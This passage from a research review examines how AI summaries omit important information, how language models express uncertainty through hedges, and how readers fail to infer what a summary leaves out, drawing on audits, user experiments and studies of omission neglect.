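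A published omission rate therefore depends partly on how thorough the search for omissions was. A hospital that replaced manual review with a tool like OmitEHR could record several times as many omissions even if its summaries had not changed.

### Supported by the source but incomplete

Most audits of AI summaries measure support, meaning whether the source backs up what the summary says. A high support score does not show that a summary is complete. For example, "The trial ran for 12 weeks" is a fully supported summary of the sleep-drug trial, but it includes only one of the ten points.

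A large audit of news summaries shows that the two measures can differ widely. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had three browsers summarise each one. A language model split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and judged whether the article supported each sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

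| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

The researchers also read 90 of the summaries closely and found that few unsupported sentences were pure invention. Most involved loose wording or background information that the browser had added. These are fairly good results for a feature that runs on ordinary web pages. But the check only looks for each summary sentence in the article, so it can't detect what the summary left out, and a browser could raise its score by writing less.

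The audit also found that 56% of articles expressing anger had summaries with less of it, and about a third of articles with a negative tone had more neutral summaries. Xia and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it probably is when an article describes a dull event in angry language. But if an article reports that residents are furious about a factory closure, their fury is part of the news, and a less angry summary may have left it out. The audit doesn't separate cases where a browser softened the reporter's language from cases where it left out what people said or felt.

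The best-known audit of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, produced much more negative results. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

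These figures conflict less with the browser audit than they appear to. The assistants had to find the news as well as report it, whereas each browser already had the article open. The audits also counted different things. The 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues read closely averaged almost ten sentences. If 2.5% of sentences contradict the source and the errors fall at random, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one error, so "2.5% of sentences" and "one summary in five" could describe the same summaries. The true share is probably lower than 22%, because errors tend to cluster.

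In the broadcasters' audit, journalists flagged missing context, the closest thing to an omission, less often than bad sourcing or inaccuracy. Clinicians checking summaries of patient records found the reverse. One possible reason is that the clinicians could compare each summary with a definite record, while the journalists had to decide how much of the story an answer about the news should include.

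### Twenty summaries of a car accident

A system can also omit a detail because it never detected it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) asked two AI models to summarise videos of a car hitting a pedestrian, then tested how a misleading summary affects the memory of someone who has seen the event.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the study's design. The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ only in the sign at the junction, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The researchers told the models to write a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words without speculation.

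Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian didn't enter the road. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and each contained between seven and 21 mistakes. Twelve of them added things that weren't in the video, such as extra vehicles.

The models probably left out the collision because they failed to recognise it in the video. They had enough space to mention it, since 300 words take longer to read than the clip takes to watch, and they are unlikely to have recognised that a car hit someone but ranked it as unimportant. If they did fail to recognise the collision, none of the methods for ranking importance would have helped, and a model asked to list what it had left out probably wouldn't have listed it either. To catch such an omission, a checker would need its own, more reliable reading of the source.

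The result shows that a long, detailed summary can omit the main event. But the 95% figure is not a reliable error rate for video summaries in general, because all 20 summaries describe nearly the same event, one of the models was small and cheap, and the researchers used a single prompt.

In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions. Some summaries named the wrong road sign. The analysis covered the 328 people who passed attention checks. Among those whose summary matched the video, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading summary. People still remembered the video as a whole, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it took place in daytime or at night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling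 readers an AI system had written the summary made no difference.

An accurate summary presumably reminded people of the right sign, so the 39-point gap combines the help from a good summary with the harm from a bad one. More importantly, the researchers edited AI-written text to swap the signs, so the experiment tested a wrong detail rather than a missing one. It doesn't show that people who read a summary without the collision would forget the collision.

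Reading an AI-drafted report may change what a witness remembers, which would make the witness less able to catch its mistakes. SmarterArticles notes that police officers in several American states already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. It would be safer for officers to write down the main events before seeing the draft, which would also give them a list of key facts to check it against.

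### How far to trust an automatic omission notice

An automatic omission notice would tell readers what important information a summary lacks. Lin and colleagues' review gives the best indication of how accurate one could be in a hospital. If a notice listed ten possible omissions, clinicians would find about three worth having if both reviewers had to agree, or about six if one reviewer's approval were enough. A doctor who knows the patient could skim such a list in a minute and ignore the unhelpful items. Patients would have much more trouble telling which items were useful.

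False alarms become a bigger problem when a summary is nearly complete. Suppose a summary should include 20 facts but omits four. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.82, the best score in Karkehabadi and colleagues' tests, might catch three quarters of the omissions while wrongly flagging a quarter of the facts that are present. It would report three real omissions and four false ones. Half of the summaries in those tests lacked the fact in question, which makes any detector look more useful than it would be on a good summary.

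A general notice such as "This summary leaves out clinically important information" would have been true of at least 24 of the 25 hospital summaries. But it would have been almost useless for deciding which summaries to check, just like a standing warning that AI can make mistakes.

There is much less evidence for a notice that nothing important is missing. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many real omissions the system failed to flag. Measuring that would have required clinicians to read every patient's full record, about 580 sentences each. The 100 sentences that OmitEHR ranks highest include only about half of those that its labels mark as reflected in the clinician's summary. Many of the others may repeat the same facts, since hospital notes are repetitive, but some omissions will never reach the final check. Readers therefore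 shouldn't conclude that a summary is complete when such a detector finds nothing.

Notices are probably most reliable where people can agree in advance on what every summary of a given type should contain. For a drug trial, a fixed list could cover who took part, the main harms, who paid and how sure the authors were. A system would then only have to check whether the report gives each item and whether the summary includes it. It could miss something unusual about a particular trial, but it would have caught both omissions that mattered to the 70-year-old.

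When a system finds an important omission, adding the missing information to the summary is often better than announcing that it is missing. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested chatbots whose stored notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and whose user had asked them to keep things simple. It distinguished between missing information and information that was missing without acknowledgement. Instructing the chatbots never to leave out anything that could affect the user's decision, safety, money or legal position, and to mention any missing details, mainly led them to admit that they had left something out. Making them first list the points the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user, brought more of the information back into the answer. Likewise, a system that can write "This summary doesn't mention that 14% of people left the drug group because of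 dizziness" can include that fact in the summary instead.

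## Hedges written by AI systems and how readers respond to them

An AI system that can't list what its summary leaves out may still warn readers when it is unsure about what it wrote. If the sleep-drug report were a poor scan, the system could write, "The gain was probably 11 minutes, but I may have misread the table." This hedge expresses fidelity uncertainty. Such hedges help only if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and if readers act on the hedges. Researchers have studied both conditions mainly with factual questions that a model answers from memory, so their results don't all apply to summaries.

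### Estimating a model's confidence

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence from its token probabilities. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", researchers can check whether it gave "B" a probability of 95% or 40%. If it gives a short answer in its own words, they can then ask it whether the answer is true and check the probability it gives to the word "true". AI companies often don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

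Repeated sampling works with any model. Researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers name the same film director, the model's confidence in that director is 0.9. The drawback is that ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

Asking a model how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words, takes little computation. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared these two methods with token probabilities and repeated sampling on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and finally the percentages that models stated. So "I am 90% sure" looks more precise than a hedge but seems to be less reliable. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

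Even the better methods are only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that AUROC scores on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

They ran a simulation to show what such a score means for a system that stays silent when it is unsure. The simulated system was well calibrated, got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 390 correct answers per 1,000 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and this share became negligible only once the AUROC reached about 0.95.

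### Faithful hedging

Because withholding doubtful answers has such serious drawbacks, Yona and colleagues want models to give them with a hedge instead. They call a hedge faithful if its strength matches the model's own confidence in that particular answer. "I'm not sure" should mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if someone asked again.

Gal Yona and others introduced a score for this in 2024, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, adopt. Each claim in an answer gets two numbers between 0 and 1. The confidence C is the share of repeated samples that don't contradict the claim. The decisiveness D is how certain the claim sounds, according to a language model that acts as judge. The answer's score is:

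F = 1 − average of |D − C| over its claims

If a system summarises the sleep-drug report ten times, and seven summaries give the gain as 11 minutes while three give 17, its confidence in "11 minutes" is 0.7. A summary that states the figure without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1, so its score for that claim is 0.7. If the summary adds "likely", and the judge takes that to mean about 70%, the score rises to about 1.

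A model that usually gives consistent answers could get a high average just by always sounding certain. To prevent this, the overall score groups answers by confidence and gives every group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1.

Eikema and colleagues trained three small open models to hedge faithfully. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, calculated the confidence in each answer and added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55. They matched phrases to confidence levels using the averages that Vogel and colleagues had calculated for human readers. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, the researchers added a stock phrase such as "It is likely" at the end. They then trained each model on its own hedged answers.

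| Faithfulness score | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Asking for hedges barely helped, but training made a large difference. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and the largest model's share of right answers fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the trained model's answers are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. This hedge faithfully reflects the model's uncertainty, but most people would prefer "I don't know".

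A more serious weakness is that the score compares a hedge with the model's consistency, not with the truth. If the report gives 17 minutes and the system misreads it as 11 all ten times, the confidence is 1 and an unhedged "11 minutes" gets a perfect score. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which hedging can't fix.

They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations, which would make a system's record look better without making its answers more accurate. A hedged error does less harm only if the reader treats it with more caution, so this definition relies on readers responding to hedges.

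### What models mean by "likely"

A hedge can also mislead if the model and the reader attach different probabilities to it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that two early models and 123 people assigned to 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 and GPT-4 on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points.

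More recent models come fairly close to human averages. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and matched them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most of the others somewhat higher than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people, but people also disagree with each other most about this word.

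The models interpret opposite terms more symmetrically than people do. Their average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. Rewording "unlikely to fail" as "likely to succeed" may therefore change the meaning less for a model than for its readers.

Petridis and colleagues tested each word without any context. They cite earlier work that found models interpret a phrase as a higher probability when it is attached to a statement the models rate as true, an effect much larger in models than in people. So a model may interpret "possible" in a source partly according to what it learned elsewhere.

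Choosing a word for a known probability seems to be harder. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, and had them pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models mostly chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the exact figures didn't solve the problem.

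This test may be too harsh. It penalized models that never used some of the phrases, and the simulated probabilities ran only from 5% to 95%, so it would also have penalized a model for carefully reserving "virtually certain" for 99% or more, as the IPCC does. In addition, six of the nine models were small open models.

Hedges are most useful to readers when answers with stronger hedges are wrong more often. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to score hedged answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, they did better than two standard methods based on token probabilities or repeated sampling. The exception was GPT-4o on one set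 of maths problems, where the scores did worse than chance and a reader who trusted the more confident answers would have been misled.

Duan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a probability for each hedging phrase a model uses. Their algorithm takes hedged answers already marked right or wrong and finds the probability for each phrase that best predicts whether an answer is right. For example, if 90% of a model's answers with "likely" are right, the algorithm treats that model's "likely" as about 90%, whatever people normally mean by the word. For rare phrases, it draws on phrases with similar meanings. The method performed about as well as those that need several samples per answer. A developer of a summarising tool could do the same, but would first need a large set of summaries that people had checked.

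The confidence values behind a model's hedges may not carry over from one task to another. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used repeated sampling to calculate the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. These averages differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set.

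Liu and Cohan found that models ranked their hedges in much the same order on every task, mostly because "no hedge at all" counted as one of the options. When they removed that option, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be more informative than which hedge it picks. Until models improve, a single kind of warning on doubtful sentences would probably be more honest than a scale from "possible" to "very likely".

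### How well readers judge an AI's answers

The most detailed evidence on readers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions with an AI system's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities.

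In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' normal style. Their confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. People were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the discrimination gap:

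| AUROC | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The overconfidence may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions spanning the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to chatbots doing better would have guessed too high. High expectations can't explain the discrimination gap, though, because people who have them can still rate some answers above others. The models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

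In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations with three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. Both wording and length strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations, with a median of between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, than in answers with short ones. They had less confidence still in a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. If summaries work the same way, a longer one will seem more reliable even if the added sentences give no information about whether it is correct.

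Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when someone had read "I am not sure" about an answer in which the model had low confidence. Both gaps narrowed. This is a simulation, because the participants had actually seen hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence. People who used a faithfully hedging system for weeks might learn to rely on its hedges more or stop noticing them.

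Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so a warning that an answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

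### First-person hedges and uncertainty displays

The wording of a hedge also affects how far people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) and *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) both draw on a 2024 experiment by Kim and others. In that experiment, "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and improved their judgments, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. In a summary of a trial, the first person also makes clear that the doubt is the AI system's and not the researchers'.

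An interface can display uncertainty graphically too. Villavicencio and colleagues showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of them wrong. The participants had degrees and some experience with language models, but no medical jobs. They could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer. A quarter saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

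- a red bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the token probability was lower

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
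| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% (odds ratio 1.62), and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This may be because most words in an answer have little or no shading, which makes the whole text look safe. Token probabilities are also a poor guide to which facts are doubtful, since a model may split probability between two synonyms and then assign a high probability to a false number.

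The diagram made people less likely to check. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. (The paper gives different click rates elsewhere, so the exact figures are doubtful.) One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised all the key information. People who saw the diagram or the single bar were less confident in their own answers, by 0.29 and 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but this didn't improve their answers.

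The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how they measured uncertainty. The researchers also didn't select the scores for quality, and they note that models often remain overconfident when wrong. A better score might have helped people more. But the results give designers reason to doubt that more detail about uncertainty will make readers more careful.

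### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

Simple labels have small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers had no label, some had links to sources, and others had a high or low confidence rating in one of several formats. Numerical ratings were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low.

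People rated answers with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those with low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation). The differences between formats were even smaller. People trusted answers with a "high" or "low" label a little more than answers with a percentage (d = 0.13, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer made a significant difference to trust.

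Unsurprisingly, a label stops mattering once readers know the truth. Its weak effect before then is more worrying, because an admission of low confidence should presumably lower people's ratings by more than 0.15 points. However, each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience whether the labels were reliable. The researchers also attached high-confidence and low-confidence labels to right and wrong answers alike. The experiment therefore shows how much people react to a label, but not how much an accurate label would help them.

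Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users suggest why the effect was weak. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence level meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought 100% would mean "100% accurate to what the source said", and another took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

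This ambiguity would be worse in a summary. "Confidence: 85%" below the sleep-drug summary could mean that the drug probably works, that the summary probably matches the report, or that it includes 85% of the report's main points. A label has to specify what the percentage measures, as in "Chance that these figures match the report: 85%".

### Hiding doubtful content

Instead of marking a doubtful statement, a system could remove it or make it vaguer. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 employees of their company, IBM, who imagined that they were journalists using AI-written biographies. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. The participants could click a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and they then judged whether a given statement about the person was correct. Each of them saw one of five versions:

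| Treatment of doubtful facts | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Correct judgments | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Left unmarked, with reliable facts in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing doubtful facts or making them vaguer led to more trust than any other version did, and to significantly better judgments than highlighting them in orange. People who saw the orange highlights made fewer correct judgments and clicked the link less often than people who saw the plain text, but neither difference was statistically significant.

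The experiment made hiding look better than it would be in practice, because human annotators had already identified which facts were wrong. The text people saw after the removals was therefore more accurate and deserved more trust. An automatic system would delete some true facts and keep some false ones. If it distinguished them as poorly as in Yona and colleagues' simulation, it would delete about half of the true facts to remove most of the false ones.

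Hiding a statement in a summary also creates an omission. If the system removes the dizziness figures because it is unsure of them, the 70-year-old loses the most important warning in the report. Making the statement vaguer does less damage. "More people left the drug group because of dizziness" would still be useful even if the system couldn't read the exact percentages. But readers should be able to tell that the system made the statement vague, because otherwise they may assume the researchers never measured the rates.

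### Standing notices that AI can make mistakes

Most AI products display a permanent notice that the system can make mistakes. Such notices may reduce excessive trust. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and others in which natural-language disclaimers about a model's limitations did so, but they also note that people often accept wrong answers uncritically despite the warnings on all the major platforms. In the memory experiment with the car accident, telling readers that an AI system had written the summary made no difference.

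At best, a notice that never changes can bring readers' overall trust closer to the system's actual reliability, but it can't help them tell accurate output from inaccurate output. If they switch to a better system, the same notice could make them too suspicious.

Personal experience may be more persuasive than a notice. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they had checked the answers because chatbots had given them wrong information before, and others became suspicious when a link didn't work. These participants included people who saw no uncertainty display, but that group still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

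### Applying these findings to summaries

Yona and colleagues explicitly leave out errors that contradict a supplied text, so the AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 doesn't measure how well a system can spot mistakes in its own summaries. In principle, a system should do better with summaries than with answers from memory, since it can compare each sentence with the relevant passage in the source.

The system can also act on its uncertainty before reporting it. Yona and colleagues argue that AI agents should use uncertainty to decide when to look something up and how far to trust what they find. If repeated summaries of the sleep-drug report differ on whether the gain was 11 or 17 minutes, the system should first reread the table, perhaps from a sharper image. A hedge is appropriate for any uncertainty that remains.

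Repeated sampling checks for contradictions, so it can miss omissions, which matter more in summaries than in short answers. A summary that leaves out the dizziness doesn't contradict one that mentions it. A system could therefore have full confidence in every sentence of a summary that omits the main harm. Developers could instead count how often each fact appears across the samples, but that count won't reveal the dizziness if the system always overlooks it.

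Readers who doubt a figure in a summary can also open the report and check it, which puts them in a better position than participants in most of these experiments. Steyvers and colleagues' participants couldn't turn their doubts into better answers because they didn't know the subject and had nothing to consult. But being able to check only helps if hedges prompt readers to do it, and the evidence that they do is weak. In the experiments with links, none of the uncertainty displays clearly led more people to check, and one led fewer to do so.

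Evidence from real conversations is slightly more encouraging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. After answers that expressed uncertainty, users were more likely both to ask for evidence or confirmation and to dispute the answer, with a small tilt towards asking. The uncertainty may not have caused this, since chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, which people would query anyway. The records also show only what users typed, not whether they opened a source, and often there was none to open. About 32% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

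A hedge in a summary should tell readers what to check and where. Readers who see "I may have misread the 11-minute figure, which comes from the results table" can look up that one number, whereas "This summary may contain errors" leaves them to compare the whole summary with the whole report.

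## Why readers seldom notice what a summary omits

Nothing in the sleep-drug summary would prompt the 70-year-old to check for dizziness, so that reader could suspect a side effect only by drawing a conclusion from the absence of information about it. Philosophers and economists have worked out what a sensible person should conclude when information is absent, and psychologists have tested what people actually conclude. Most of those tests predate AI summaries or didn't use them.

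### Silence in conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation normally assume they are cooperating. He described this assumption as a set of maxims, including quantity (give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more) and relation (be relevant). Hearers expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they draw conclusions from what speakers leave out. If you ask a friend about a sleeping pill and the friend replies, "I fell asleep faster," you assume the pill didn't also make your friend dizzy, because a cooperative friend would have told you.

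Sometimes hearers draw the opposite conclusion. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader knows that such a letter ought to discuss philosophical ability, and so concludes that the pupil is bad at philosophy. Someone who had never seen a reference letter might take it as mild praise.

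If a summary mentions no harms, a reader who treats the AI system like a cooperative friend will assume the report contained none worth mentioning.

### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, reached a very different conclusion about sellers. Their argument, often called unravelling, needs four premises:

1. The seller knows how good the product is, and buyers know that the seller knows.
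2. The seller can reveal this at no cost. It can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check.
3. The seller always wants buyers to think better of the product, and buyers know this.
4. Buyers reason correctly about silence, and the seller expects them to.

Suppose a company knows what share of users its pill makes dizzy, and buyers think 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% are equally likely. If companies never published the figure, buyers would assume the average, 10%. A company whose true figure was 0% or 5% would therefore gain by publishing it. Once buyers expect that, they infer that a silent company's figure is 10%, 15% or 20%, which averages 15%, so a company at 10% publishes too. That leaves only 15% and 20% for silent companies, so a company at 15% also has a reason to publish. Only a company at 20% has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its figure from its silence,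 so they learn every company's figure without any law requiring disclosure.

The argument mostly fails for an AI summariser. The third premise is false because the system isn't selling the drug and normally gains nothing if readers think well of the drug, though a shop that runs its own summariser may be an exception. The second premise fails when length is limited, because including one fact means leaving out another. The first can fail too, since a system can't disclose something it never detected, such as the collision missing from nearly all the video summaries of the car accident. So the 70-year-old shouldn't conclude that the drug causes dizziness just because the summary doesn't mention it.

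### What a summary's silence is worth

How much a reader can learn from silence depends on how reliably the system reports that kind of fact. Let h be the share of trial reports that contain a serious harm, and m the chance that the summary mentions the harm when there is one. If the system never invents harms, Bayes' rule gives:

P(harm | silence) = h(1 − m) ÷ [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)]

If 30% of reports contain a serious harm, the results are:

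| Chance that the summary mentions a harm | Chance of a harm, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

A reader who trusts the system like a friend assumes the bottom row applies. The truth may be closer to the second row, since models left out roughly half of the conditions in the hospital records. Models may do better with serious harms than with minor conditions, but a reader can't know whether they do. In the 50% row, when a summary doesn't mention a harm, the chance of one falls from 30% to 18%, which is mildly reassuring but far from ruling it out.

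### Too little suspicion of silence

People seem to infer too little from silence, even when the other side has an obvious reason to hide something. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple laboratory game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

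This is enough to stop the unravelling. If buyers in the pill example keep assuming 10% whenever a company gives no figure, companies at 15% and 20% can safely stay silent. The average risk for those companies is 17.5%, so buyers underestimate it by 7.5 percentage points.

Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, and most people who read AI summaries don't get it either. Someone who never opens the trial report doesn't find out what the summary left out, so they don't learn to be more suspicious next time.

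Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* describes experiments in which shoppers were also much too forgiving when marketers deliberately withheld information. Even people who notice the gap may not suspect that the marketer is hiding something unless someone strongly flags the omission.

If people are too trusting when a seller leaves information out, they are probably at least as trusting when a summariser with no apparent motive to mislead does the same. This is an inference, because these experiments didn't involve AI.

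### Omission neglect

People in the game and the shopping experiments could have wondered why someone was silent. But people often don't notice that anything is missing, which psychologists call omission neglect.

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, describe a 1992 experiment in which people read either a few or many good things about a camera. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras were about equally favorable and confident in both cases, even though the short description left out features they considered important. They became more cautious only when the researchers made them aware of the gaps.

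Sanbonmatsu and colleagues suspected that a description also influences what people think matters. They had 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the most important features to consider in any bicycle. The table shows how many of the four features in each set they listed on average:

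| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | From the set they had read | From the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

Whether the comments were favourable made no clear difference overall. The gap was not statistically significant among the 18 students who knew most about bicycles, but that group is too small to show that experts are immune.

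If the same thing happens with AI summaries, "11 minutes faster over 12 weeks", with no mention of the dizziness, suggests that speed is what matters in a sleeping pill and makes a reader less likely to think of asking about side effects.

### Feeling informed by half the story

People can also feel fully informed after seeing only one side of an issue. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay open and hope for rain, or merge with another school. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for just one side.

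People who had read only one side rated their information just as adequate as the control group did (an estimated difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of −0.021 to 0.022). They also felt just as competent to decide, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, against 65). But about 88% of those who had read only the case for merging favoured it, compared with about 55% of the control group and 23% of those who had read only the case against.

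Some participants who had read one side then received a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to keep their first opinion, and about two-thirds did. But enough switched that, taken together, they favoured the merger about as often as the control group. This combined figure could hide some remaining bias, because the two groups that had read opposite sides started out leaning in opposite directions. Participants' average confidence also fell from 71 to 67 after the second article. An omission therefore seems fairly easy to repair when people have no strong prior views and someone supplies the missing facts.

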